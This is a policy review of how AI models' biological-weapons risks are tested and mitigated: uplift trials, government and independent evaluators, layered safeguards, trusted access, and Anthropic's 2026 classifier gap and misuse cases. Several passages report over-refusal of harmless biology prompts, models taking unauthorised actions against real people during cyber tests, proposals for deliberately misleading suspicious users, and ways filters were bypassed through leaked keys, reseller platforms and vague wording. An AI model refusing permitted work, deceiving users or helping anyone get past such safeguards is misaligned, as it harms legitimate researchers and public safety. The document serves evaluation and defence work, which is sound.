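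The original analysis counted 56 of the 77 people in the AI group as having requested the right pieces, but many of them also requested extra pieces and then used the wrong ones. By their final attempt, only 29 had both the right pieces and a suitable method, and 12 of those succeeded. The success rate for the hands-on part was therefore 41% (12 of 29), rather than the 21% implied by the original count (12 of 56).

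This weakens the case that hands-on skill was the main obstacle, but people who chose correctly may also have been more careful at the bench, so the others might have failed even with good advice. The internet group did about as well on this task without AI, which suggests that the models helped roughly as much as a web search.

The trial also suggests that people can learn some laboratory skills on their own. Hong and colleagues had expected keeping cells alive to be difficult without a mentor, yet more than half of the internet group managed it. Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026) argue in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* that the simplest path to misuse needs only foundational skills of this kind. But only nine of 153 people completed all three core tasks, even though someone else had built and stocked the laboratory.

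### Why plans and laboratory results disagree

In a separate 2026 trial, novices worked at a computer on eight sets of biosecurity-relevant problems, for up to 13 hours. Chan and colleagues report that those with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet. The models included o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4, which were also available in the Active Site trial, so the trials' results must differ mostly because of the tasks and how people used the models.

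On a written task, a participant can copy out the model's answer, so the score partly measures the model, although the novices in the computer-based trial did worse than the models did alone. In a laboratory, someone has to act on the answer, notice when something has gone wrong and describe the problem well enough to get useful advice. Participants varied widely in how they did this. In Active Site's AI group, 40% never uploaded an image, though a photograph might have helped a model to spot a fault.

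Results also depend on how the work is scored. A grader can give a plan partial credit even if one of its steps would fail, but in a laboratory one mistake can undo the whole task. Active Site's main outcome required success at three tasks, two of which more than four fifths of participants failed. A model could therefore help many people get further without changing how many finished, and the step-by-step results suggest that this is roughly what happened.

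Written and laboratory trials can both misjudge how much AI helps, and neither is always more accurate. A plan that graders rate highly may contain an error that only a failed experiment would expose. An eight-week laboratory trial can miss benefits that would appear over six months, when a persistent person would have time to recover from early mistakes. Written trials may be the better guide for people who already have bench skills, because those people are likely to need the most help with planning.

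### Results that are old when they appear

Hong and colleagues published their results in February 2026, almost six months after the last session. METR (2026), in a post by one of the trial's co-authors, notes that companies launched four new frontier models during the trial. Participants could use two of them, but GPT-5 arrived about two weeks before the end and Claude Opus 4.1 only four days before. The result therefore applies to models that leading companies had already begun to replace.

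In their reanalysis, SecureBio and RAND researchers found that 2026 models no longer made several of the consequential mistakes and coped better with badly written questions. They expect future trials to find more uplift. That is a reasonable inference, but novices may not be able to follow the better advice, and nobody appears to have published a repeat of the trial with newer models.

After seeing the 2025 results, the forecasters expected little change from a repeat in 2026. Their median prediction was that 7% of the AI group would succeed, rising to 11% by 2030. They also lowered their median estimate of the chance of a major human-caused outbreak in 2028 from 0.3% to 0.2%. If a repeat found that 25% of the AI group and 5% of the internet group succeeded, they said, their estimate would be 0.7%. A new trial could therefore change expert opinion about the danger substantially, which is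 a reason to avoid long delays between trials.

### The companies' joint study

In September 2026 the Financial Times reported on AI companies' efforts to reduce biological risks, including a laboratory study coordinated through the Frontier Model Forum and Sentinel Bio, a pandemic-prevention nonprofit. OODA Loop's *‘All it will take is one screw-up’*, a summary of the article, explains that biological testing is harder than cybersecurity testing because testers can measure hacking ability in digital environments.

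The Frontier Model Forum's *Latest from the FMF* had earlier described the study, in which novices would attempt a multi-step procedure in a biosafety level 2 laboratory, the second lowest of four containment levels. One group would have AI and the other only the internet. This design matches the Active Site trial, which both organisations funded, so it is almost certainly the same study and its results have been public since February. If the companies have started a second round with newer models, there is no public information about its design or participants.

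Companies have good reasons to run such a study together. METR points out that most of the cost is fixed, because adding another model is easy once researchers have recruited participants and set up the tasks. Joint work also fits the Frontier Model Forum's wider aim, set out in its *AI-Bio Workstream*, of developing common approaches to biological thresholds. If each company used a different trial, nobody could tell whether a difference between two models' ratings came from the models or the trials.

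Because the joint design let participants switch freely between three companies' products, the result cannot show which products helped or misled them. A company could not use this result alone to argue that its own model was safe.

The trial's independence is a more sensitive issue. Hong and colleagues state that the funders were consulted on parts of the design but had no authority over it. Staff from six developers, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, helped with design and operations. An advisory board reviewed the ethical risks of publication and authorised it. The Forum had promised an "independent" board, but the Forum and Sentinel Bio each had a representative on the board. Nothing suggests that these representatives interfered. But if a future trial found large uplift, an industry body would have a say in whether and when the public learned of it.

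### Cost, delay and safety limits

The Active Site trial cost $1.9 million, which METR compares with an estimated $0.4 million for the Virology Capabilities Test and $2.9 million for LAB-Bench. Finding skilled staff is a bigger obstacle than funding. The trial occupied four people for more than a year, including the time to design and pilot the tasks, obtain ethics approval and recruit participants.

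Companies usually have only days or a few weeks between finishing a model and releasing it, so they cannot run a trial like this for every release. METR proposes running one about twice a year to check whether the quicker tests used in between are still a good guide. A company that later learned its safeguards were too weak could tighten them. This would not work for an open-weight model, because the developer cannot recall copies people have already downloaded. METR also wants companies to build safeguards before a trial shows they are needed, since developing and refining them takes months.

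Safety requirements limit how realistic a trial can be. The virus in the Active Site trial cannot replicate on its own, and Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* notes that scientists generally consider it simpler to build than influenza. The researchers kept the tasks biologically separate, so nobody carried one piece of work through from start to finish, and trained safety officers watched throughout. They also left out buying materials and setting up a laboratory.

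Most of these simplifications made success easier than it would be for a real attacker. Other features of the trial made it harder, including the eight-week limit and the ban on asking anyone for help. METR says it is not yet clear whether such trials overestimate or underestimate AI's real-world effects.

The biggest gap is that no laboratory trial appears to have tested whether AI helps trained biologists, who are closer than novices to being able to cause serious harm. Trained biologists are harder to recruit, and a task safe enough for novices might be too easy for them to show whether AI helps. A novel research problem would be a better test, but researchers would struggle to define success in advance, and the trial would become more like dual-use research as the problem got closer to weapons work.

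## Testing by governments and independent evaluators

Companies decide how to test their own models, how thoroughly to do it and how much of the results to publish. Outside testers provide a check on those choices. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and the UK's AI Security Institute examine many leading models before release, and private groups such as SecureBio do similar work. But none of them has the legal power to stop a release, and the public cannot tell whether the newest American review process covers biology.

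### Why biology needs outside testers

A company has an interest in the results of its own tests. If it finds that a model could help someone make a pathogen, it may have to postpone a launch, pay for stronger safeguards or refuse questions that customers want answered. This interest can affect the results even if no one cheats. Testers decide how many attempts to allow, when to stop improving the prompts and how to interpret an ambiguous score, and a launch date may lead them to stop a little early.

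Governments hold knowledge about biological weapons that companies cannot easily get. The United States ran an offensive biological weapons programme until 1969, and its intelligence agencies have since studied those of other countries. Some officials are therefore likely to know which problems delayed teams of trained scientists. A company's testers can check a model's answer against published research, but they may not recognise that a dull-looking detail would have saved a state programme years of work. A government specialist might recognise this, and might also see that an alarming answer would not help anyone make a weapon.

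Even a company that obtained this knowledge would have trouble using it, because a test built on it would list the hardest steps in making a weapon, with the answers, and would itself be an information hazard. Government laboratories already have secure buildings and staff with security clearances, but officials may be unable to explain their concerns to people without clearances. A company might then have to block an answer without knowing exactly what was wrong with it.

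### How a pre-release evaluation works

Few evaluations are public enough to follow from start to finish. A useful early example is the 2024 joint test of an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet by the American and British AI Safety Institutes, as they were then called. Later evaluations add some details.

Before a government institute tests a company's models, the two sign an agreement. MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft, and xAI* reports that the American institute's agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic date from August 2024, and that CAISI has since renegotiated both to reflect the Trump administration's priorities. Companies join voluntarily and want their secrets protected in return. The executive order of June 2026 suggests what the terms cover, listing confidentiality, cybersecurity, insider risk, intellectual property and nondisclosure.

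The developer then supplies a version of the model. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, a May 2026 notice from the standards agency that houses CAISI, says developers "frequently" provide models with reduced or removed safeguards, so that refusals do not hide the model's capabilities. In 2024 the institutes tested both Claude's biological abilities and its safeguards. Ideally, testers would have a separate version of the model for each kind of test.

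A model without safeguards is also dangerous to store, because a thief would get its full abilities. Outside testers have had accidents in cybersecurity work. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*, reports that a Meta model broke into another company's systems after Irregular, a private testing company, misconfigured the test. The British institute turned off some safeguards for its cyber tests and counted 19 unauthorised actions by Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol against real people and organisations. A biology test is less likely to go wrong in that way, but the testers still need security as good as the developer's.

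Evaluators can have little time to test a model before its release. SecureBio had access to two pre-release versions of GPT-5.5 from 2 to 9 April 2026. Eight days were enough for question sets, agent tasks and questioning by biologists, but not for a laboratory trial. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* also notes that pre-release testing sometimes happens under significant time pressure. A company can give testers more time by supplying an earlier version, but if it keeps training the model, the results may not apply to the version it releases.

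Testing varies by evaluator. CAISI can bring in specialists from other agencies through the TRAINS Taskforce, a group of government experts on AI and national security, and its agreements allow testing in classified environments. The government may therefore run biological tests whose questions the developer never sees.

The developer receives the results and decides what to do about them. According to NIST, the agreements support "voluntary product improvements". If testers found that a model gave dangerous help with a virus, the developer could add a filter and ask them to test it again, or it could release the model unchanged.

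In the 2024 case, the institutes published a joint report about a month after Anthropic released the model. The Center for AI Policy's *Bio Risks and Broken Guardrails* (2024), a commentary from an advocacy group, found "significant shortcomings" in both the biological and the safeguard results. Evaluators do not routinely publish even this much. CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, including some of unreleased models, and its notice gives no results for any of them.

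### What the British institute has found

The UK AI Security Institute has published some of its general findings about biology in its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which draws on two years of research. The report compares models with PhD-level experts on writing protocols for laboratory work in chemistry and biology. Its charts show the best model at each point in time. They are good evidence of how fast AI capabilities are advancing, but they are not enough to determine whether a particular release was safe.

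Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK’s AISI finds* reports that the institute also studied practical work and found that novices who could consult a language model could complete difficult laboratory tasks. Models were also significantly more helpful than PhD-level experts at troubleshooting experiments. With a model's help, designing a plasmid (a loop of DNA used to carry genes into cells) might take days instead of weeks. The institute concluded that some barriers that restrict risky research to trained specialists "are eroding".

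That finding sounds more alarming than the result of the Active Site trial, in which AI made no clear difference to whether novices finished the work. Both findings could be right, because novices who succeed with a model might also have succeeded without one. In the Active Site trial, five people completed all three core tasks with only the internet.

The troubleshooting result is harder to dismiss, because a novice without a mentor is likely to get stuck when an experiment fails. It also agrees with SecureBio's Virology Capabilities Test, on which leading models outscore virologists. SecureBio and the British institute do not develop frontier models, and they reached similar conclusions using different methods, so their results are better evidence than a developer's account of its own model. Neither result shows that a novice could carry out the advice.

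### The May 2026 agreements

On 5 May 2026 CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, adding to its earlier ones with OpenAI and Anthropic. They cover evaluation before and after release, and joint research. CAISI also became the industry's main point of contact in the US government for testing commercial AI systems.

The announcement refers to "national security-related capabilities and risks" without mentioning biology. That category presumably includes biological weapons, but the announcement does not list the subjects CAISI must test, so a reader cannot tell whether a particular model had a thorough biological evaluation, a quick one or none.

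Chemistry provides a clearer example of the institute's work. *DualChem* (Sehwag, 2026) introduces a benchmark that the data company Scale AI developed under a research agreement with CAISI, by then renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). Government experts advised on the benchmark's scope and how to classify its questions. It tests whether a model will give answers that could support either legitimate chemistry or harm, and where existing safeguards fall short.

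FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) describes DualChem as a way to help agencies judge the risk from models used in chemistry. The same arrangement could work for biology, with officials steering a public test towards the subjects that worry them without publishing everything they know. But the public test would have to leave out the most sensitive questions, so the institute would still need a secret version.

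### The June 2026 executive order

President Trump created a separate review process with Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026. Anthropic had announced in April that its Mythos model was unusually capable at hacking, and the order mainly responds to that kind of risk. *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, as the order is titled, directs officials to develop classified benchmarks for "advanced cyber capabilities" and set a threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the American electronic intelligence agency, decides which models have reached that threshold.

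A developer can then give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other "trusted partners", who get it ahead of the public. The government and the developer choose these partners together, partly to strengthen the security of critical infrastructure. The order states that this part of it does not authorise a mandatory licence or permit for new models.

The order does not mention biology. A model that was mediocre at hacking but could do the work of a leading virologist would not qualify as a covered frontier model. This gap may be small in practice, because the strongest general-purpose models tend to be good at both hacking and biology. The order also does not direct anyone to test a covered model's biological abilities during the 30 days, which is a bigger problem.

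### The unpublished framework of August 2026

The order gave officials 60 days to design the voluntary framework for all this. Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) reported on 3 August that the White House had met the deadline but would not disclose what the framework contained, who had seen it or when companies would start using it. The next day officials went over it with a few companies. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported that only companies taking part in the process would get the details.

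Most of what outsiders know comes from people familiar with those meetings. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), the framework covers closed-source models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, but does not clearly define either phrase. Officials from several parts of the administration carry out the review. They encouraged companies to submit models as close as possible to the planned release version.

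During the review, the model stays in a high-security environment with detailed logs of who uses it, and the company's own employees have limited access. Nolan observes that this would restrict internal use of unreleased models, which many earlier proposals overlooked. If the limits applied to the company's safety testers, they would lose up to 30 days of their own testing, including tests for biological risks.

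| | CAISI agreements, May | Executive order, June | Framework, August (as reported) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Models | Those of companies that sign | Models above a classified cyber threshold | Closed, state-of-the-art models with "national security risks" |
| Who reviews | CAISI, with experts from other agencies | The NSA director decides which models are covered | Officials from several parts of the administration |
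| Time allowed | Not stated | Up to 30 days before release to trusted partners | A 30-day review before release |
| Biology | Not named | Not named | Unknown |
| What the public can read | An announcement | The full text | Press reports |

Public evidence is mixed on whether the framework covers biology. Rozen (2026), in *US finalizes voluntary AI safety tests, White House official says*, describes it as a set of voluntary cybersecurity tests that measure hacking ability, which matches the order. But "national security risks" is broad enough to include biological weapons, and a review by several agencies could include people who know about them. The framework may therefore allow biological testing, but there is no public evidence that it requires any. For now, CAISI's agreements seem better suited to that work.

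The framework leaves open-weight models out of the pre-release review, which is a serious gap for biology. A developer cannot recall such a model, and users can remove its refusals, so a biological test does the most good before release. The framework also states that nothing in it should restrict open models after release.

Governments can still test an open-weight model after release, since anyone can download it, but by then they can only warn people. Including open-weight models in a voluntary American process would also not have brought in many Chinese developers, whose models Nolan describes as the ones that most worry Washington. The American and British institutes have jointly tested one Chinese model, Kimi K3, but UK AISI's published preliminary assessment concerned its cyber abilities.

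Britain's future access is also uncertain. Axios found it unclear whether any foreign government would qualify as a trusted partner. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, also asks whether the framework prevents companies from sharing models with other governments. If it does, biosecurity could suffer more than cybersecurity, because the British institute already does biological testing that the American framework may not cover.

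The White House had not published the framework by 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. Conner reported the same on 13 October, two weeks after companies signed the separate White House Accord.

### Private evaluators and outside reviewers

Private evaluators can have deep access to a model without any authority over it. OpenAI gave SecureBio versions of GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol with biological content filters disabled, and SecureBio published its own report on each. But the developer chooses when an evaluator gets access, to which version and for how long. A developer that disliked a report could refuse access next time, and the evaluator would have no legal right to it. This can put pressure even on an evaluator that takes no money from the developer.

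Being paid by the developer also makes an evaluator less independent. The auditors promised in the White House Accord will have this problem because each company hires its own. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) proposes using federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, to assess models under the June order. These centres already have secure facilities, and their contracts restrict outside work, so they do not depend on developers for money. Federal agencies would still make the final decision.

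The proposal also responds to the NSA director's double role under the order, which is to set the standard and decide which models meet it. An independent assessor could catch errors the agency missed. However, the Federation chose its candidate centres for their experience with AI and cybersecurity. A version for biological risks would need centres with virologists and people who have studied past weapons programmes.

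Anthropic's policy also requires the company, in some circumstances, to commission an external review of one of its regular Risk Reports. The reviewers assess the company's reasoning rather than test the model. When Anthropic introduced this rule in February 2026, it promised to appoint experts without major conflicts of interest, show them a report with few or no redactions, and have them review it publicly.

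Such a reviewer would see much more than MCNAIR did when it examined the CB-2 decision on Mythos 5.1 from public evidence. With the full report, the reviewer could tell whether Anthropic had redacted a passage because it was dangerous or embarrassing. But Anthropic chooses the reviewer, and the reviewer cannot block a launch. Risk Reports also cover the company's models as a group, so criticism of one model's biological assessment could arrive long after people had started using that model.

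Outsiders depend on what developers and testers publish. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) consulted 23 experts from government, academia and elsewhere when they wrote STREAM, the reporting standard that the spring 2025 company reports largely failed to meet. They want reports to explain what a test measures, how the testers ran it and how the result influenced the company's decision. Government institutes could follow much the same standard without publishing any test questions.

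### The dispute over secrecy

Governments have good reasons to classify some tests. Developers could train a model on published questions, which would make its score meaningless. In biology, the choice of questions might also reveal which obstacles the government considers most important, and so help a weapons programme set its priorities.

Those reasons apply much less to the rules of the process. Constantin (2026), in *The White House says its AI framework is done*, explains that the benchmarks and thresholds are classified but the framework itself is not. An attacker would probably not benefit from knowing whether biology is on the list of subjects, which agency leads the review or how a company can challenge a decision, but developers and the public would.

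More than 25 organisations from the left and right made a similar case in a September letter asking the White House to publish the framework. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reports their argument that secrecy favours the biggest developers, which have seen the rules, over smaller and open-source companies that mostly have not. Protect Democracy, a nonprofit, had already sued federal agencies, and it was concerned that an undisclosed process could conceal corruption (Hale, 2026, *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework*).

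Some critics want to move the process as well as make it public. Representative Lori Trahan, who has co-sponsored a bill on frontier AI oversight, told Nolan that it "belongs in a civilian agency, where it can be seen and questioned". A purely civilian process would have a weakness in biology, because much of the relevant knowledge is classified. CAISI is a possible compromise, because it belongs to a civilian department but can work in classified environments and consult experts from other agencies. However, it has no public set of rules and no obligation to report its findings.

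Some also fear that voluntary review has become a form of licensing. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* recounts the events. On 12 June, ten days after the order, the Commerce Department applied export controls to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, which ended public access to them. Two weeks later, OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request. In July the administration approved a wider release.

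The Center is a left-leaning think tank, but some people on the right agree. *What Should Be Done* (2026), a post from the Foundation for American Innovation, argues that the order established an involuntary approval system for frontier models. Just Security, a law and policy journal, points out that the administration could not lawfully create a licensing scheme unless an existing or new law authorized it. Even so, a developer would find it hard to refuse a request from a government that has just imposed export controls on a competitor.

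The Center for American Progress accepts that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate, and thinks the government may need the power to restrict dangerous models temporarily. It wants Congress to define that power and require disclosure and court review when it is used. Those protections would also be valuable in biology, where a government might have to act on evidence it could not publish.

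Informal licensing could also make developers less honest in biological testing. A developer that expects a worrying virology result to lead to export controls has a reason to test less thoroughly or share the result later. If it expects no consequences, it has little reason to act on bad news. Published rules would help with both problems because companies would know in advance what each result would lead to. Panjabi (2026), in *I served as the White House’s top biosecurity official*, argues that voluntary safeguards are not enough and that governments need clear triggers for action before a crisis. Officials could publish the consequences of failing a biological test while keeping the test questions secret.

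## Releasing a model that crosses a threshold

When a model's biological test results are worrying, its developer can hold the model back, release it with safeguards, reserve its biological abilities for vetted users, or try to remove the hazardous knowledge. The leading developers mostly combine safeguards with vetted access, blocking dangerous questions from the public and relaxing some of the blocks for biologists they have checked.

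Holding a model back does not remove all risk, because staff and contractors may still use it. In April 2026 an outside tip led Anthropic to a few contractors who had exploited a flaw to get a key to its models. According to Constantin, the key gave about two weeks of access, without the filters that block biological questions, to Mythos Preview, a model Anthropic had not opened to the public. A model that a company never plans to sell may also get less testing. In August Anthropic disclosed an internal model, somewhat more capable than Mythos 5, that had not been through all the company's usual pre-release tests.

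### Five kinds of safeguard

A safeguard is any measure that makes a model harder to misuse. The Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Taxonomy of Frontier AI-Bio Misuse Mitigations* (2025) groups safeguards by what they do. The last column of the table shows how these groups apply to open-weight models.

| Group | Examples | What it can miss | After open-weight release |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Capability limitation | Filtering training data; making a trained model "unlearn" | Knowledge the model pieces together from harmless material | Can still help |
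| Behavioural alignment | Training the model to refuse | Requests that get past the training | Users can train it away |
| Detection and intervention | Filters on questions and answers; monitoring of accounts | Harm spread across many innocent-looking requests | Users can leave it out |
| Access control | Identity checks; blocked countries; staged release | False identities and hidden locations | No control over downloaded copies |
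| Supporting ecosystem | Synthesis screening; vetting of laboratory staff | Suppliers that do not take part | Still works |

When the Forum published its taxonomy in July 2025, only refusal training and automated monitoring of questions and answers appeared in every member's safety framework. The taxonomy classed identity checks as experimental or only proposed, but within nine months OpenAI had launched a biology product that depended on them.

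Two of the proposals rely on deception. A developer could train a model on plausible errors about dangerous procedures, or quietly give worse answers to a user who seems suspicious. The Forum warns that either could mislead a legitimate researcher, who would have no way of knowing.

### How the layers work together

Suppose a stranger asks a model for dangerous help with a virus. The company first checks the account, including where the request comes from and whether the user has special approval. A classifier then screens the question. If the question gets through, the model may still refuse. If the model starts to answer, a second classifier screens the text as it is generated and can stop it partway.

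Slower checks come next in the plan Anthropic published in October 2024. A small, cheap model scans conversations and passes suspicious ones to a stronger model, and people review the difficult cases. If someone has found a way past the filters, the company retrains them to block that method. By February 2026, the safeguards Anthropic listed for models that need ASL-3 protection included live classifiers, offline monitoring, access controls and a bug bounty, which pays outsiders to report weaknesses.

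Each of these layers misses different things. An account check reveals little about a customer who comes through an intermediary. Refusal training changes how a model behaves but leaves its knowledge intact. A filter has too little context to tell vaccine research from weapons research when the two require the same experiment. Monitoring over weeks can reveal a pattern, but only after the model has answered, and only if the company has kept records.

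Layering safeguards works well if the layers fail for different reasons. If three layers each miss one dangerous request in ten, independently, only one dangerous request in a thousand gets past all three. But if a single fault disables all three, every request gets through. A company therefore needs to know what its layers have in common as well as how well each performs.

### What the safeguards cost biologists

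Models that refuse the most dangerous questions also tend to refuse more of the harmless ones. In the BioTIER tests, Claude Opus 4.7 answered only 78.7% of the harmless biology prompts, little better than Sonnet 4.6. Marshall and colleagues also found that Anthropic's models were more likely than others to refuse conceptual questions as well as practical ones. A student trying to understand an idea may therefore be refused, just like someone asking for instructions.

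Better-targeted filters can evidently stop more dangerous requests without blocking much more ordinary biology. When Gemini 3.1 Pro began refusing far more of the risky prompts, its answer rate on harmless ones changed by no more than about two percentage points.

BioTIER's figures for harmless prompts understate how much refusals hinder working scientists. The benchmark counts refusals of dual-use prompts as correct, so it records a success when a model refuses a virologist's routine question about measuring a pathogen.

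Marshall and colleagues, who work on biosecurity, describe a persistent concern that strict models will fail researchers, clinicians and teachers. Turner's difficulty in getting models to help with a review of biosecurity tests suggests that the concern is justified. No survey appears to have measured how often models refuse working biologists' requests or how much work the biologists lose as a result. Developers have some room to adjust their safeguards, and Constantin reports that Anthropic loosened those for biology on one of its public models in 2026.

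### Trusted access for biologists

Trusted access means giving vetted users abilities that a company blocks for everyone else. This lets the company keep public filters strict without stopping legitimate research. It also addresses the access problem left over from the H5N1 dispute.

| | Who qualifies | Who decides | What it unlocks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI, Trusted Access for Biology Research | Organisations with a verified identity and a suitable research purpose | OpenAI | Its mainline models for approved biology work |
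| OpenAI, GPT-Rosalind Discovery | Approved organisations and US university laboratories | OpenAI | A specialised model for everyday research |
| OpenAI, GPT-Rosalind Research | Organisations that pass a further review | OpenAI | More capable models for frontier biology |
| Anthropic | Partners judged on trustworthiness and benefit (2024 plan) | Anthropic | Safeguards adjusted to the partner's work |
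| Google DeepMind | "Trusted partners" and researchers | Google DeepMind | Its latest AI systems, for example to design vaccines |

OpenAI has published the most detailed rules for trusted access, in *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research*. An applicant must prove its identity and affiliation and describe work that fits its institution's mission. The terms also cover channels for reporting misconduct, controls against misuse by insiders, and a named person who oversees the access. A customer that suspects misuse must tell OpenAI within 24 hours. Approved uses range from vaccine development to supervised teaching. OpenAI can suspend access at its sole discretion.

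GPT-Rosalind, a separate family of models for the life sciences, launched in April 2026 for business customers in the United States and became available worldwide on 11 September, according to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑Rosalind for life sciences research* (2026). OpenAI looks for research with a clear public benefit, good internal oversight, and secure systems that only approved staff can use.

Approval for the Discovery tier, which covers tasks such as reviewing literature and planning experiments, does not carry over to the Research tier. OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind for life sciences research* also specifies stricter monitoring for Discovery than for Research. This makes sense if thorough vetting can replace some of the monitoring, but OpenAI then monitors users of the most capable models less closely, so an employee who turned malicious after approval would be harder to catch.

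University laboratories in the United States can apply through their lead scientist. Laboratories elsewhere need a business or enterprise agreement, which a small institute may not be able to afford. OpenAI's Rosalind Biodefense Program offers free API access to the model for defensive projects such as disease surveillance.

Anthropic and Google DeepMind have been less specific than OpenAI. In 2024, Anthropic planned to assess each partner's trustworthiness and the benefit of its intended use before adjusting the safeguards. *Our approach to bioresilience* (2026), from Google DeepMind and Isomorphic Labs, describes more than 15 partnerships formed over a year with governments, biosecurity organisations and research groups, but gives no eligibility criteria. Unlike OpenAI's pages, the announcement doesn't give a virologist enough information to work out what to prepare for an application.

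In all these programmes, the company that sells the model also decides which customers to trust. It makes money by approving customers but risks its reputation if it approves a dangerous one. Large drug companies with compliance departments will probably find the process easiest, and small laboratories hardest, whatever the merit of their research.

### The August 2026 access gap

In August 2026 Anthropic disclosed that its biological blocking classifiers had not covered conversations with people it pays, through outside vendors, to talk to its models and rate the answers. The gap lasted from May 2025, when the company first released a model with ASL-3 safeguards, until April 2026. About 50,000 people had access, and they generated around 133 million exchanges.

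The fault was a marker meant only for internal use, which switched off both the blocking and the logging, so no suspicious exchange reached a reviewer. The remaining protection was the vendors' own vetting, and Anthropic acknowledged that many vendors could not have screened out even the least skilled kind of attacker its policy covers.

Anthropic then used Claude Sonnet 5 to screen every message sent through these platforms during the period. It flagged 1,197 conversations as high risk. Anthropic's own teams accounted for 757 of them, and all but 62 of the rest came from red-teaming. Staff read those 62 and a random sample of 30 of the red-teaming conversations. They found a handful that were potentially dual-use, but no clearly concerning misuse.

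The review is weakest on red-teaming conversations, where an attacker could most easily have hidden. Anthropic conceded that a malicious person could probably have got a job at one of its vendors before April 2026, and that a red-teaming role would have been enough. Dangerous questions from someone in that role would have looked like ordinary work. Staff read only 30 of the 378 flagged red-teaming conversations. Even if a random sample of that size contained no misuse, there could still be as many as 34 cases in the whole set, at the usual 95% confidence level. Reading the remaining 348 would have narrowed that range with little extra work.

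Anthropic considers it very unlikely that the gap raised real-world risk, partly because most of the conversations were short. It still corrected its February risk report, which had not considered these platforms. It raised its rating of the risk its models posed at that time, for known chemical and biological weapons, from very low to low. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (ai.rud.is, 2026), a blog post on the security findings, calls this a "quiet retroactive downgrade".

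The company's larger worry is that it may have other gaps of the same kind. In *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), Mowshowitz agrees this is the right worry, and thinks that someone who claims to have beaten the classifiers may well have bypassed them instead of tricking them. Mowshowitz still accepts a low rating for overall biological risk.

Finding this fault required someone to check which traffic the filter covered. A bug bounty would not have found it, because it tests whether people can fool a running filter. The auditors that companies promised to hire under the White House Accord could check the filter's coverage without knowing any biology.

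### The September 2026 misuse cases

A month later, Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) detailed its five cases of possible biological misuse, none of which involved Fable or Mythos models. Anthropic believed it was the first private company to publish such evidence from its own platform.

The first case began in May 2026, when a classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application. The project aimed to make chikungunya, a mosquito-borne virus that causes severe pain, spread more easily and escape immunity. The applicants appeared to be civilians, but the work was to take place at a military research institute. Anthropic traced the request to a platform that gave dozens of life scientists covert access to Anthropic's models from countries the company does not serve.

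The platform's developers described academic researchers as customers who were sensitive to Claude's refusals, and they had a competitor's model answer the questions that Claude's strict filters blocked. Anthropic banned the accounts and notified the affected AI companies and government authorities. The operator returned within days, and Claude later helped edit the chikungunya group's research documents.

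In the second case, a researcher at a credible institution exchanged thousands of messages with Claude about how bird flu adapts to mammals. The classifiers on Anthropic's stronger models confined this work to Claude Sonnet 4 and Haiku 4.5, and the company judged that the help was mainly clerical. The BioTIER results show the same difference in protection, as those two models refused 28.1% and 41.1% of the risky prompts, while Anthropic's most heavily protected models refused more than 90%.

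The third case involved a reseller with more than a dozen customers. One customer had Claude Opus 5 write a complete grant application on orthopoxviruses, the group that includes the smallpox virus, in about an hour. The classifiers allowed it because the project aimed to weaken a virus, but knowing which genes help a virus resist the immune system is equally useful to someone who wants to strengthen it.

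The last two cases concerned toxins. One researcher built a collection of venom molecules and software to improve them. The stated aim was to find painkillers and other medicines, but some of the molecules act on targets involved in paralysis. Another researcher redesigned toxins for a national research programme and told Claude to keep the descriptions in progress reports vague. The classifiers let most of this through because Anthropic had designed them to stop novices from making known weapons, not to judge experts' new molecules. Anthropic banned the accounts for using Claude from unsupported regions.

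Anthropic did not claim that any of these scientists intended harm. A progress report might be vague to conceal weapons work, but also to protect an unpublished discovery or comply with a secrecy rule. The researchers may not know the purpose of their work. Anthropic gives the example of Biopreparat, the Soviet weapons programme, where most of the thousands of researchers believed they were doing basic or defensive science.

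Two outside experts who read the report before its release were more alarmed, Volz reports in *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons*. Andrew Weber, a former Pentagon official in charge of biological defence, called the cases "chilling examples of state-sponsored biological weapons developers" using leading models. Susan Monarez, a microbiologist who briefly led the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, saw real-world support for the fear that bad actors are covertly using AI to improve their chances.

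Weber assumes an answer to a question Anthropic could not settle. Jacob Klein, the company's head of threat intelligence, told Volz that "what we don't know is if the research was meant to be weaponised". Other outsiders cannot check whether it was, because Anthropic withheld the names of the institutions and countries, along with some of the biological details, to avoid exposing individuals to harm. The cases are strong evidence that scientists at institutions of concern want American models and will hide their location to get them, but much weaker evidence of weapons programmes. When Anthropic examined 30 days of activity linked to adversarial state institutions, it found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science.

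Anthropic concluded that trusted access is the only safe way to offer frontier biological capabilities, and Weber also wants to limit them to trusted researchers. Identity checks would have exposed the hidden customers in the first and third cases. But the bird flu researcher worked at a credible institution, and an identity check can't show what someone will do with the results. Companies will therefore probably judge many applicants by their country and employer, which will also exclude innocent scientists.

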